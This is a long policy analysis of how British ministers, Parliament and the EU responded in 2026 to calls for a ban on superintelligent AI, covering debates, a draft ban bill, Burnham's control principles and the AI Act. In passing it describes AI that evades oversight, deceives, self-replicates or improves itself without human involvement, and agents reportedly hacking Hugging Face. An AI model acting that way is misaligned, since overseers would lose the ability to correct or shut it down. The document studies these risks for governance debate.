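Iqbal Mohamed, an independent MP, opened a debate on AI safety in Westminster Hall, a second debating chamber where MPs can raise a subject and a minister has to reply. PauseAI, another campaign group, had helped him prepare. He warned that superintelligence might end the human species and asked for an AI bill and perhaps a new select committee. Most of the MPs who spoke after him talked about other subjects, such as chatbots, fake images, sign language and copyright.

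Ben Lake of the Welsh party Plaid Cymru asked for a global prohibition on superintelligence "until we can understand and control it", with the United States and China taking part. He challenged the minister to bring the AI powers together for another safety summit, as Britain had done in 2023.

Narayan was replying to his first Westminster Hall debate. According to the transcript on Parallel Parliament, he referred to Lake's points by name and said that Britain was working with allies to "shape responsible norms for frontier AI" and leading discussions at the G7, the OECD and the UN. He did not say whether those norms should include a prohibition or whether Britain would host a summit, and he did not use the word "superintelligence" in his speech. He said of the promised bill that the government did "not speculate on legislation".

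The minister had about eight minutes to answer fifteen speeches, so he was bound to miss some points. He did respond to Lake's request, but he answered a more general question about international cooperation.

The Conservative spokesman, Ben Spencer, was more direct about international rules. He called it "naive at best and dangerous at worst" to think that hostile states would observe them. He at least gave a reason for rejecting Lake's proposal, and MPs could have disputed that reason. But Spencer was in opposition, so he was not stating British policy.

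### Lord Fairfax's three requests, 8 January

Lord Fairfax, a Conservative, based his debate on an October 2025 warning from Sir Ken McCallum, the head of MI5, Britain's domestic security service. McCallum had spoken of a possible future danger from autonomous AI that "may evade human oversight and control". He added that he was not forecasting "Hollywood movie scenarios", but that it would be reckless to ignore the potential for harm.

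Fairfax asked the government to recognise publicly that superintelligence poses an extinction threat, to prevent its development on British soil, and to champion an international agreement prohibiting it. Lord Goldsmith supported a prohibition until people know how to control such systems. He suggested that a government might start with the hardware, because the most advanced models need scarce chips, which companies make with scarce machines and install in large data centres. He also asked whether data centres should have emergency shutdown mechanisms, as nuclear power plants do.

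Lord Leong, a government whip who also speaks for the technology department, accepted more of the premise than ministers usually did. According to the record on Parallel Parliament, he said that MI5's warning was not about panic or science fiction, and that AI had to work "on a scale and at a speed within human control". He added that some experts thought AGI could arrive by 2030. He cited the institute's tests of more than 30 frontier models and up to £15 million for research on keeping advanced AI controllable.

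Leong partly met Fairfax's first request by acknowledging the danger of losing control, but he did not mention extinction. He also did not mention a ban in Britain. He responded to the request for an international agreement by listing international bodies where Britain discussed AI.

Near the end Leong said, "Safety is not about stopping progress." This was the closest he came to a refusal. But Fairfax had asked the government to stop one kind of AI, and Leong's remark leaves open whether superintelligence counted as progress the government wanted to protect.

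Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, interrupted to ask whether regulating AI only where people use it gave its developers "a free pass". Leong replied that AI had several layers, such as infrastructure, data and models, and asked "at which level are we going to regulate?" He said the government was still working out what was best. His personal view was that one bill to cover all of AI would be very difficult because it might miss something. That is a fair objection to a general AI law, but neither a ban on superintelligence nor the manifesto's promise about a handful of companies would have covered all of AI.

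Leong promised to write to members whose questions he had not answered, and his letters may have been more direct.

### Lord Hunt asks about regulation, 26 January

Lord Hunt, a Labour peer, asked what plans the government had to regulate the development of superintelligent AI. The government's usual reply, about regulation at the point of use, would not answer a question about development.

In the exchange recorded on Parallel Parliament, Lloyd said that people disagreed about how to define superintelligence and "whether it is achievable". She said the AI Security Institute was looking for emerging risks, including "pathways towards any kind of superintelligence", and that existing regulators would learn from its findings. Hunt asked her to start talking to other countries about safety controls. She replied that most AI should be regulated at the point of use, but agreed that working with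 other countries was critical.

Clement-Jones asked how the government could claim to take superintelligence seriously when, 18 months after the election, it had not even published a consultation. Lloyd said she would keep members informed "should and when we bring forward a consultation ahead of any potential legislation". In July Vallance had said the government would launch a consultation. Lloyd did not commit to either a consultation or a law, and no minister had announced a change of policy.

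Baroness Harding, a Conservative, asked for a commission on superintelligence like the committee the philosopher Mary Warnock led on embryo research. The government set up that committee in 1982, and it recommended banning experiments on human embryos after 14 days. At the time, scientists could keep an embryo alive for only about two days, so Parliament could settle the moral limit before the technology reached it. Harding wanted a commission because she feared that the AI Security Institute studied what AI does and not what it should do. Lloyd replied that the institute "looks at the science and the implications of AI" and works with other researchers. Her answer described the focus Harding had complained about, and she did not say whether there would be a commission.

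### The moratorium debate, 29 January

Three days later, Hunt asked what plans the government had "to bring forward proposals for an international moratorium on the development of superintelligent AI". It was the most direct question about a halt that any minister faced in this period, and it was the subject of the whole debate.

Hunt argued that rival states had agreed on arms control during the Cold War and could do so again. He also cited Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who had said at Davos the week before that he would support a pause if other companies and countries joined. Lord Strasburger called a moratorium and binding regulation "our only hope", and the Bishop of Hereford thought it the only safe way forward. Baroness Foster, a former first minister of Northern Ireland, asked the government to declare extinction from superintelligence a national security priority and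 to lead efforts to prohibit its development. She mentioned the October statement and its 800 prominent signatories.

Others disagreed. Lord Tarassenko, who had talked to people at the AI Security Institute, said a moratorium would be unenforceable. Baroness Neville-Jones thought one was highly desirable but impossible while Trump was president. Lord Markham, speaking for the Conservatives, worried that a one-sided moratorium would let North Korea or al-Qaeda develop superintelligence first, although Hunt had asked for an international one. Lord Stevenson, a Labour peer, hoped the minister would confirm that the government had "no plan to suppress the development" of superintelligence.

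Lloyd had requests to say yes and one to say no, along with several possible reasons for refusing, but she used none of them. Her speech does not contain the words "moratorium" or "superintelligence". According to Parallel Parliament, she said that AI must remain "secure and controllable", and described the work of Ofcom, the communications regulator, and of the financial regulator. She also said that the institute's priorities included tracking abilities that could help AI evade human control, and listed the international bodies in which Britain was active.

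She said she could not "speculate on any further legislation". Ministers often say this, and it is reasonable for domestic bills, which the government announces in its own time. It does not fit Hunt's question well, because a government can propose a moratorium to other countries without first passing a law. Saying that the government had no plans to propose one would have been an ordinary parliamentary answer.

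Lloyd came closest to addressing the moratorium at the end of her speech. She spoke of Britain's ambition to lead the world in developing and deploying AI, adding, "This is the way that will keep us safest of all." She said Britain's resilience depended on being competitive in a world that runs on AI. She then listed a £500 million fund for British AI companies, five zones for data centres and training in digital skills.

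Hersey (2026), in *UK govt counters AI superintelligence moratorium call with strategic safety push*, read this as a dismissal of Hunt's proposal, which is probably what Lloyd meant. If safety comes from leading in AI development, a country that agreed to stop developing the most advanced form of AI would become less safe. But Lloyd did not say this, and someone could accept everything she said and still support a moratorium on superintelligence. For example, Britain could lead in medical AI while nobody built a superintelligence. The speech implies a rejection and a reason for it, but contains no explicit answer to Hunt's question.

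### Thirty-eight out of fifty

On 3 February Baroness Berger, a Labour peer, asked what assessment the government had made of when superintelligence would be developed and how it would affect the United Kingdom. Unlike Hunt, she did not ask for any action. Leong's first reply was five sentences and about 100 words long, according to the transcript on Parallel Parliament.

The minister began by saying that there was considerable debate about superintelligence. This is true and relevant to a question about timing, but it describes other people's opinions, and Berger had asked for the government's.

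His second sentence did the most to answer her. Some experts, he said, believed that AI could exceed human capabilities by 2030, which would significantly affect the economy and national security. That gave her a date and two areas of impact. The date was still not the government's assessment, however, and Leong did not say whether ministers found it plausible. Nor did he say whether the effects would be good or bad. (In January he had given the same year for AGI, which is a lower bar.)

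He then said that the AI Security Institute helps the government assess serious risks. So Berger learned who would make an assessment, but not whether anyone had made one or what it found.

In the fourth sentence, Leong changed the subject, saying that understanding the risks would help Britain to "reap the benefits of AI such as economic growth and public sector efficiency". Understanding the risks and gaining the benefits are linked, because people may be slow to adopt technology they do not trust, but Berger had not asked about adoption.

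He ended with the AI Opportunities Action Plan, the government's programme for using AI to improve the economy, and was pleased to report that the government had met "38 out of our 50 commitments" in 12 months. The last two sentences make up more than half of the reply's words, and neither mentions when superintelligence might arrive or what it would do to the country. A country could complete all 50 commitments, with more data centres and better-trained workers, and be no better prepared for a machine that it could not switch off.

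One part of the plan was relevant. When the government responded to the plan in January 2025, ministers agreed to keep supporting the AI Security Institute and said they intended to give it a basis in law. If Leong had reported progress on that, the plan would have belonged in his answer. He had also opened a reply with the plan on 22 January, but it fitted that question better because Lord Pitkeathley had asked how Britain was preparing for AI's risks and opportunities.

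Leong did not say whether the government had made its own forecast, which was the first half of Berger's question. She seems to have taken his answer as a forecast, since she thanked him for indicating that superintelligence was expected within a couple of years. He had attributed that date to some experts, and he did not correct her.

Leong answered the follow-up questions in much the same way. Berger asked when regulation would come, and Leong said that the government would legislate "where necessary" but carefully. When Tarassenko proposed a working group of experts on superintelligence, Leong gave a relevant and unusually specific answer, saying that the institute tested models against "clear red lines, including autonomous self-replication and deception". But he did not say whether the government would set up the group, or what would happen to a model that crossed a red line. He also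 said that the institute had run more than 30 such tests in the last couple of months, whereas Narayan had written in October that it had tested over 30 models since November 2023. Leong may have been counting something else, or he may have misremembered his brief.

The last deflection was the plainest. Viscount Colville asked whether the government might adopt a requirement like California's that developers publish an assessment of catastrophic risks before releasing a frontier model. Leong agreed that the issue was important but did not address publishing risk assessments, and instead said that Britain was investing in its own AI companies, would teach AI skills to 10 million people by 2030 and would support small businesses.

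Some of the questions strayed just as far from the subject. Lord Ranger asked how small AI companies could win government contracts, and Leong answered him quite fully. Questions like his took up part of the few minutes available to peers who wanted a clear statement on superintelligence.

### The committee that did not ask

Nobody asked about a ban or superintelligence when Narayan gave evidence to the Joint Committee on Human Rights on 25 February, just after an AI summit in New Delhi. A select committee can question a minister for much longer than a debate allows, and the transcript of an earlier session shows that this one had already heard about existential risk from the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy.

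In the Joint Committee on Human Rights' uncorrected transcript, *Human Rights and the regulation of artificial intelligence* (2026), Lord Rook asked how the international conversation had moved on since the Bletchley summit. Narayan replied that it now focused on people's daily experience "rather than much more abstract, very long-term questions" of how AI might transform the economy or pose fundamental risks. He called this "a very helpful shift". He said Bletchley had been "a very insular, elite conversation" among about 250 people, whereas some 250,000 had attended the summit in India, where governments discussed harms such as violence against women and girls.

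This may be the most revealing thing a minister said all winter, because Narayan was not reading out an approved text. He welcomed the fact that governments were talking less about the long-term risks, although in December and January he had signed written answers saying that advanced AI "must be taken seriously". The two positions are compatible if he thought the institute should study those risks while politicians dealt with present harms. (In India, he had also helped to launch the *International AI Safety Report*, which covers loss of control.) But a minister who held that view probably would not propose a moratorium, since governments would have to spend years negotiating over the questions he was glad to hear less about.

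Baroness Chakrabarti got further than most by asking which British regulators could block an AI system if someone found a serious risk at the design stage. Narayan pointed to conditions on automated decisions about people, and said that most other rules let a regulator assess compliance after release. When she suggested that Britain had no system of prior approval like the one for medicines, he said that AI was "much more similar to, say, the internet". Three regulators had already told the committee that none of them could declare a new AI product unfit for use. Regulators without that power could not stop a company from training a superintelligence either, which weakens the government's line about existing regulators.

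Dame Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons technology committee and was sitting in as a guest, asked whether the government still planned to put the AI Security Institute on a statutory footing. Thirteen months earlier, the government had said it intended to do so. Narayan, the minister responsible, said he had seen "no reason to suggest that its institutional design requires reform", though he would keep the matter under review. The institute's testing still depended on companies agreeing to it, and he thought that was working well.

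On 20 May, an MP told Narayan that leading scientists feared existential risks on a par with nuclear or biological threats, and asked what concrete steps the government would take beyond voluntary agreements. In the answer on Westminster Brief, Narayan cited the rules that apply at the point of use and new powers to regulate chatbots. Those powers would cover a superintelligence only if its makers offered it to the public as a chatbot. In June, when peers asked about global governance of AI, the government again said that Britain was "well placed to lead", partly through the institute, according to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence*.

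## Did Britain change its position in autumn 2026?

In autumn 2026 the British government began to sound much more worried about losing control of AI, but it still did not support a ban. In September it refused to support a bill that would prohibit superintelligence, a clearer answer than any minister had given in the previous year. On 30 November Andy Burnham, who had become prime minister in July, told MPs that AI might advance faster than people's ability to control it. He proposed an international agreement on human control but did not reverse the September refusal.

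### Sobel's bill

Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, introduced his bill on 8 September under the Ten Minute Rule, which lets a backbencher make a short speech in favour of a new law. Its official title is probably the Artificial Superintelligence Bill, the name used by Stan, who links to Parliament's page for it. Out-Law News' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* calls it the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill.

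ControlAI drafted the bill with help from Daniel Greenberg, a parliamentary lawyer, according to its *UK ASI Draft Bill*. The draft, titled *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, has 42 sections. It predates Sobel's speech, so Parliament's version may differ in places.

The definition of superintelligence covers any AI system, regardless of how intelligent it is, that could seriously damage British security because it can "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services or the police. A narrow system that was very good at hacking might therefore be illegal, even though a system that outdid every living mathematician would be legal if it posed no threat to these bodies.

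This definition fits the fear of losing control, but its boundary is uncertain. In late November a cyberattack, which Burnham thought AI tools had enabled, forced the Department for Work and Pensions to take services offline. The attack made part of the government less effective for a time. A prosecutor might argue that the tools met the definition, and a court would have to decide whether the damage to national security was serious enough. People had probably directed the attack, but that would matter little because the definition depends on what a system can do.

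The draft would make it a crime to deliberately work to develop a superintelligence, to recklessly risk developing one, or to deploy or operate one. It also lists four skills that would bring a system closer to superintelligence if it could carry them out with little human direction: attacking computer networks, manipulating people into harmful acts, acquiring money, and developing dangerous technology such as weapons. Work designed to materially improve any of these skills would count as helping to develop superintelligence. Companies could not defend themselves by showing that they meant well or had followed a voluntary safety code, such as the Seoul commitments of 2024.

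A separate offence covers AI that does AI research with "material autonomy". A system has material autonomy if it determines or strongly influences the aims, designs or methods of the research, and no person has specified or approved them before each important stage. The Future of Life Institute had left open how much automation would count as recursive self-improvement, and this definition is a workable answer. A laboratory could let AI write all its code as long as a person approved the plan before each important stage.

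Elsewhere, the draft excludes "nominal or perfunctory" human involvement, but this rule omits those words. A laboratory might therefore stay within the law even if a manager approved forty plans a day without reading them.

Under the draft, individuals could go to prison for life, and companies could pay £18 million or 10% of their worldwide turnover, whichever is greater. Courts would normally have to order that the models involved be destroyed. The draft also includes enforcement powers that the AI Security Institute does not have. It gives them to the Home Secretary, who is responsible for policing and domestic security, rather than to the technology minister. Inspectors could enter a laboratory and test its models without letting the company watch. The Home Secretary could order work to stop, and in an emergency could do so for up to six months at a time even if nobody had broken the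 law.

All this would apply only if a substantial part of the activity took place in the United Kingdom. Google DeepMind, which has its headquarters in London, would have to take the law seriously, but OpenAI could train a model entirely in the United States without committing an offence. The drafters therefore also required the government to seek a worldwide prohibition, with inspections and measures to induce reluctant countries to join. The government would have to convene or co-convene a meeting of ministers at least every six months, and prepare plans in case somebody built a superintelligence elsewhere.

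A duty to seek an agreement is easy to satisfy, since a government can try and fail indefinitely. But ministers would also have to report to Parliament every year on what they had done, and set out their negotiating objectives in the first report. In January Lord Hunt asked about the government's plans for an international moratorium and did not get an answer. The bill would require ministers to give Parliament a written one.

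Like the Sanders–Casar bill in Washington, the draft has no conditions for lifting the ban.

### "Not the right approach"

The government had decided its position by the day Sobel spoke. Figueiredo (2026) reported in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* that it would not support the ban but was "exploring" narrower measures against risks to national security.

Three days later, more than 70 MPs and peers wrote to Burnham asking him to support the bill. The signatories came from several parties and included 15 former ministers and Robin Butler, a former head of the civil service. They also asked Burnham to use Britain's G20 presidency in 2027 to pursue an international agreement through what they called "a coalition of the willing". Sobel had argued in PoliticsHome for putting AI safety on the G20's agenda.

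The letter measures support for a ban better than ControlAI's list of more than 125 parliamentarians, who had endorsed only binding regulation. If most of the signatories came from that list, little more than half of the parliamentarians on it were willing to ask explicitly for a prohibition. Some of the others may not have seen the letter in time.

Stan reported that the government replied that the bill was "not the right approach". This appears to be the first time a British government has clearly refused a ban on superintelligence. But the government did not say it opposed every kind of prohibition, and someone who rejects life sentences for AI researchers could still support a different ban. The government has not announced the narrower measures it was exploring, unless it meant the cyber security plans described below.

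The bill's second reading, when MPs debate its principle and decide whether it should go further, was due on Friday 13 November. There is no sign that they debated it or voted on it. The Commons sets aside Fridays for private members' bills, and those introduced under the Ten Minute Rule wait behind others. When time runs out, a single MP can block a bill by calling out "object". This usually happens to such bills and probably happened to Sobel's, since a debate on banning superintelligence would have attracted some coverage.

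Parliament's committees were also having trouble getting answers. On 4 September Dame Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, wrote to Kanishka Narayan about the OpenAI agents that had hacked Hugging Face. She asked in the letter (House of Commons, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026) whether voluntary commitments were still enough or the government was considering "additional statutory requirements". She wanted a reply by 18 September, but it is unclear whether she got one. The Business and Trade Committee (2026) had asked in July to meet the AI Security Institute and waited almost two months for anyone to confirm the request.

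### Narayan's autumn

Narayan, the minister for AI, now attended Cabinet. In February he had welcomed governments spending less time on "abstract, very long-term questions" about AI. By 2 December newspapers were reporting that he feared human extinction. His remarks in between make this apparent change of view less clear-cut.

Asked about a former Anthropic researcher's warning, Narayan told Fortune on 28 September that countries needed to "harden and build defenses" against AI (Ahmed, 2026, *U.K.'s AI lead calls for countries to 'harden and build defenses'*). According to *Kanishka Narayan says countries must harden their defences against AI* (Stan, 2026), he said that the risks had grown and that testing was not enough. This was notable because ministers had answered almost every question about superintelligence by pointing to the institute's testing.

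Three days later he complained that there was too much "doomerism" in Westminster and said he wanted the government to find a middle ground between that and "boomerism" (PoliticsHome, *There Is Too Much Westminster 'Doomerism' About Artificial Intelligence, Says AI Minister*, 2026). "Doomerism" can mean the belief that AI might kill everyone, or the fatalistic belief that catastrophe is certain. A minister who had just called for stronger defences could easily object to fatalism, because defences are pointless if disaster is certain.

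Reports of what the AI minister said on 2 December differ. The most cautious is the Press Association's *AI minister says he's worried about risk of human extinction* (Lynch, 2026), which says he "has suggested he is worried" about the possibility. *Ai Apocalypse* (Powell, 2026) describes him as "incredibly worried", and a Taiwanese report, *英國人工智慧部長憂AI致人類滅絕 建議民眾開兩個帳戶防駭* (蕃新聞, 2026), uses a phrase that translates as "very worried". Lynch's "suggested" may mean that he agreed with an interviewer's question instead of raising extinction himself.

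Even the mildest version goes further than Lord Leong did in January, when he accepted the danger of losing control but did not mention extinction. However, Narayan announced no new policy to address his worry. His practical advice that morning was about cyberattacks. *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?* (Barker, 2026) reports that he suggested people open a second bank account "to add a bit of resilience". The Taiwanese report adds that he wanted Britain to develop its own AI, with British values built in.

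His tone changed more than the content of his remarks. He had accepted since at least September that the risks were growing, and by December he was willing to sound frightened, two days after the prime minister had done the same.

### 30 November

Burnham had sounded less alarmed in his first months as prime minister. He faced questions in the Commons about reports that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from the institute, and about an Anthropic researcher who put the risk of human extinction within ten years above 10%. He acknowledged "risks to national security", according to AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*, which was similar to what ministers had been saying for a year.

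Burnham went much further on 30 November before the Liaison Committee, which consists mainly of the chairs of Commons select committees and questions the prime minister a few times a year. Liam Byrne, a Labour MP, asked about companies that were using AI to improve AI "without humans in the loop" and the risk of losing control. Burnham answered by reading from a letter he had received the day before. *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026) contains the full exchange.

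The institute's directors had written the letter (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*), and the government published it that afternoon. They told Burnham that companies were using AI to build their next models and that there was evidence this was speeding up development. They said it was "highly uncertain" how far this speedup would go, including whether AI could build more capable AI with no human involvement. They believed, though again with high uncertainty, that AI "could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control" it.

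They wrote with less hesitation that current safety techniques had "significant limitations" and that there was "no reliable evidence they will be adequate for substantially more capable systems". The Straits Times quoted this passage in *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). It is at least as important as the passage Burnham read out, which is a forecast, because it is about methods that researchers can already examine.

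Burnham sounded more certain than his advisers. After reading their first passage, he added that the prospect of recursive self-improvement had "come a lot closer in recent months". The Straits Times credits this remark to the institute, but the transcript shows it was his own. ABC News' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) reports that he also told the committee "we're at the tipping point", though in his written statement he said only that the world was "approaching" one. None of this contradicts the letter, but people who read only the headlines might not have guessed how unsure the directors were.

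He also conflated the misuse of AI with the loss of control over it. He said that more AI-assisted cyberattacks had been reported to Britain's cyber security centre in November than in the previous six months combined, and he linked this to the attack on the Department for Work and Pensions. These attacks are good evidence that criminals or hostile states are using AI, but weak evidence that AI will escape its users' control.

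In the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), Burnham stated a core principle, that "humans must always retain control over AI systems". He called for urgent international agreement on four "guardrails":

- AI does what people want, and people can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about the risks and quick to report incidents.
- Independent experts can check that developers are managing those risks. Burnham told the committee that the experts might be "embedded within the AI labs".
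- The public can be confident that AI is a force for good and that bad actors cannot get hold of it.

He wanted the G20 to adopt a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety at the summit he will host in November 2027. At home he announced a new Cabinet committee on AI, which he would chair, to manage the technology safely and "unlock the opportunities". He offered other countries the institute's expertise, and his office pointed to another £500 million in the Budget for testing frontier AI, cyber defence and protecting public services.

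The only legislation in the statement was the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which deals more with the victims of attacks than with AI developers. It would require essential services such as hospitals and water companies to report serious attacks within 24 hours, and would fine those that failed to take proper precautions. AI developers were asked to be transparent and responsible, but nothing in Burnham's plans would set a deadline for a laboratory to report the escape of an AI agent, even if the agent attacked a hospital.

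Byrne said the principles echoed many of those in a report on AI safety that he and his colleagues had published about two weeks earlier. If so, Burnham was adopting ideas that already had support among senior MPs, which may explain the friendly reception. In a harder follow-up, Byrne said that Anthropic had recently redacted much of the evidence in an outside evaluator's report on its work, and asked whether the leading companies would really accept such principles. Burnham replied that people in the industry had told him intervention was needed. That is encouraging, but it doesn't show that the companies would agree to publish the kind of evidence Anthropic had redacted.

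### Would the principle stop anything?

Taken literally, "Humans must always retain control" would forbid building or running an AI that people could not correct or shut down. It would allow a superintelligence that people could reliably control. The signatories of the *Statement on Superintelligence* might also accept such a system once their two conditions were met.

The two positions differ on what a company may do before anyone knows whether it can keep control of a system. Under a prohibition, the company has to wait until others are satisfied that it can. Under Burnham's principle as he has explained it, a company that expects to keep control can go ahead, and people should "step in" if it turns out to be wrong. Stepping in later works if a system fails slowly and visibly, but it works badly if the system can hide what it is doing from its overseers, and campaigners want a ban because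 of systems like that.

Burnham could have drawn a stricter conclusion from his own advisers' letter. If people must *always* retain control, and there is no reliable evidence that present techniques can control substantially more capable systems, then it seems that nobody should build such systems yet. This comes close to an argument for the conditional prohibition his government had turned down in September. Burnham did not make that argument and would presumably reject it, but he would then have to explain why always retaining control does not require evidence in advance that control is possible.

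It is also unclear who would judge compliance. The third guardrail gives independent experts something to check, and the institute is the obvious candidate to do this in Britain. But its access still depends on the companies, one of which had reportedly just withheld a model. Burnham did not say who would decide that a developer had lost control, or what would then happen to that developer.

Suppose a laboratory in London lets a group of AI agents design and train its next model for a week, with staff checking only at the end. Under Sobel's draft, this would probably be a crime from the first day, and the Home Secretary could order the laboratory to stop. Under the guardrails, the laboratory should tell the government about the risks and let experts examine how it manages them. Even if the experts objected strongly, the agents could continue, although Burnham had just described a process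 close to this one as a dangerous tipping point.

No current project appears to have stopped because of his statement. Anthropic announced in November that it had delayed training its next model (Hindustan Times, *'Extinction in few years'*, 2026), but the company made that decision itself and can reverse it.

### How large a step was it?

This went well beyond what ministers had been saying. In January Baroness Lloyd answered a debate on a moratorium without using the word "superintelligence". Ten months later the prime minister named recursive self-improvement as a danger, published his advisers' warning about it and made control of AI the main goal of Britain's G20 presidency. He also shifted attention from the use of AI to its development. Regulation at the point of use does not cover a model still inside a company, but experts working in the laboratories could examine one if companies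 let them in. The letter-writers of September got part of what they had asked for, since Burnham is now seeking an international agreement, but without the prohibition they wanted.

Burnham's tone was newer than his core principle that AI must remain under human control. The 22 leaders who published their call in September had already stated that principle, though Britain was not among them at the time. Burnham did not mention the "binding regulation" that Labour had promised in 2024, and British developers' legal duties did not change between 29 November and 1 December.

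The government therefore changed its account of the danger but not its position on a ban, which made that position harder to defend. A government has little reason to prohibit superintelligence if it thinks the technology is a distant possibility, but if it believes control could soon be lost, it needs to explain why testing and openness would be enough or why a ban would not work. Burnham did neither in his statement.

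Neither ControlAI nor the Future of Life Institute appears to have responded publicly to the statement in its first few days. The institute's complaint about the 22 leaders would apply equally to Burnham, since Brakel (2026), in *We must pressure AI companies*, wanted governments to limit recursive self-improvement as well as insist on human control. The Hindustan Times reported that on 5 December Jaan Tallinn, an Anthropic investor and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, said no government had fully grasped what was coming, though he saw minor progress. He may not have been referring to Britain.

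### Who else would have to agree?

The G20 includes the United States, China and the European Union, so a Manchester Compact could in principle bind all four governments covered here, at least politically. But the group works by consensus and cannot enforce what its leaders sign. Burnham would need President Trump to agree, and in September Trump dismissed the need for any guardrail beyond a strong president.

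Britain has some influence, mostly because of its institute. The American counterpart gets about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of the British budget, according to ABC News. Governments without testers of their own may welcome the offer of help, which gives them a reason to cooperate with Britain on testing, though not necessarily to accept limits on their own companies.

António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, made a similar appeal a week before Burnham. On 23 November he called on countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, backed by independent oversight, Al Jazeera reported in *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026). His deadline falls in the same month as the Manchester summit. The two efforts could support each other, or governments could use each as an excuse to wait for the other. A framework for managing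 risks could include a ban, but would not necessarily do so.

Burnham accepted that the world could not wait until November 2027 to act. A year is a long time to wait if recursive self-improvement is now much closer. No other government appears to have replied to him publicly by early December. The institute is due to publish details of its proposed international standards before the G20 meets in Miami, where Britain takes over the presidency, and this will give other governments a more specific proposal to respond to.

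## What did the European Union do instead of proposing a ban?

The European Union has banned certain uses of AI since February 2025, but not superintelligence. Developers of the most capable models must assess and reduce the risks these models create, including loss of control, and since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine those that don't. The Commission does not appear to have endorsed or rejected a prohibition.

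### A list of forbidden uses

Article 5 of the AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, originally prohibited eight ways of using AI on other people. They include scoring citizens on their social behaviour, reading employees' emotions at work, scraping photographs of faces from the internet to build recognition databases, and manipulating people in ways that seriously harm them. The Act forbids selling or using a system for these purposes, so Article 5 does not prohibit a machine merely for being far more intelligent than any human. Using such a machine for harmful manipulation would be illegal, as it would be with a less capable system.

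The Commission drafted the law in April 2021, 19 months before ChatGPT came out, and modelled it on product safety rules, which sort products by what they are for. That doesn't work for a model that can do almost anything, so legislators added separate rules for general-purpose models late in the negotiations. In autumn 2023 France, Germany and Italy opposed making even these rules binding and wanted companies to follow codes of conduct instead. Legislators were debating whether to regulate the most capable models at all, and a ban was not part of that debate.

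The EU could still propose a ban on superintelligence through the AI Act's annual review. Each year, the Commission must consider whether the Act's list of prohibited practices needs changing, and in 2026 the Parliament and the member states agreed to extend the list to AI that makes sexual images of real people without their consent. Superintelligence would be an odd addition, though, because the list covers uses of AI.

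### Duties for the largest models

The Act's rules for general-purpose models depend on "systemic risk", which roughly means large-scale harm that comes from the abilities of the most capable models and can spread widely. The Act presumes that a model poses this risk if training it took more than 10^25 operations. The Sanders–Casar bill uses the same figure for its pause.

A developer can try to rebut the presumption, and the Commission can designate a smaller model that it considers equally capable. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold, or of learning that it will cross it. Because companies plan their computing in advance, the Commission should often hear about a model before training ends. The developer then has four main duties:

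- evaluate the model, including by attacking it to find weaknesses;
- assess and reduce the systemic risks it could cause in the EU;
- record serious incidents and report them;
- protect the model against theft and tampering.

The Act mentions loss of control in its preamble, not in the articles that impose these duties. The preamble repeats the Bletchley Declaration's phrase about "unintended issues of control" and adds the risk of models copying themselves or training other models. A preamble helps courts interpret a law but doesn't create duties.

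The Code of Practice of July 2025 is much more explicit. Independent experts, including Yoshua Bengio, wrote it to show developers how to comply with the Act. Its safety chapter requires every signatory to examine four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. Loss of control means people "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". The experts listed possible causes including deception, resistance to changes in the model's goals, and AI that creates or improves other AI on its own. This last cause, recursive self-improvement, was therefore in an official European compliance document more than a year before Andy Burnham warned MPs about it.

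Signatories also promise to go ahead with developing, releasing or using a model only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable. Companies made a similar promise at Seoul in 2024, but a regulator can now question their judgement. Each company still writes its own criteria for what is acceptable. The *Statement on Superintelligence* would require a developer to wait for broad scientific consensus, whereas the code lets the developer decide whether the risks are acceptable and requires it to defend its reasoning to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules.

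OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the safety chapter. A company that does not sign must still obey the Act and show its compliance in another way.

### Could the Commission stop a superintelligence project?

Suppose an American company is training a model that its own testers think will soon be able to design its successors. If the company plans to sell the model in Europe, the Commission can use powers it has had since 2 August 2026 to demand documents, examine the model or appoint experts to do so, and require the company to reduce a serious risk. If that fails, it can restrict the model's sale in the EU or have it withdrawn.

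These last powers cover access to the European market. Nothing in the Act explicitly lets the Commission order a company to stop training, although a lawyer might try to argue that a pause counts as a measure to reduce risk. A company could therefore lose its European customers for the new model and keep building it in California. If it believed that superintelligence was close, it might accept that loss.

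A developer that neglects its duties can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For the uses forbidden by Article 5, the maximum rises to 7% or €35 million. A company with a turnover of €10 billion could therefore pay up to €300 million for failing to check whether its most capable model might escape human control, and up to €700 million for selling emotion-reading software to offices.

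The Commission's position is even weaker if the company uses the model only internally. The duties apply to developers that place a model on the EU market, and the preamble suggests that purely internal use does not normally count, though it might if the model is essential to a service the company sells or if its use affects people's rights. A superintelligence could do all its damage without ever being on sale. The Act also excludes AI made solely for military, defence or national security purposes, so it would not cover a government's own project.

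The Act has a disputed exemption for research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, which does not cover "testing in real world conditions". If this exemption is as broad as it sounds, a company can test a dangerous model in any other way before release.

The Commission reads the law differently. In guidelines published in July 2025, it treated a model's life as beginning with its main training run, so a developer has to assess risks from then on. The two readings are compatible if the duties apply during training only for models that later go on the European market. But then the AI Office might not know whether it had authority over a training run until the company decided whether to offer the model in Europe.

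Even where the law is clear, somebody has to understand the models well enough to apply it.

### What did members of the European Parliament ask?

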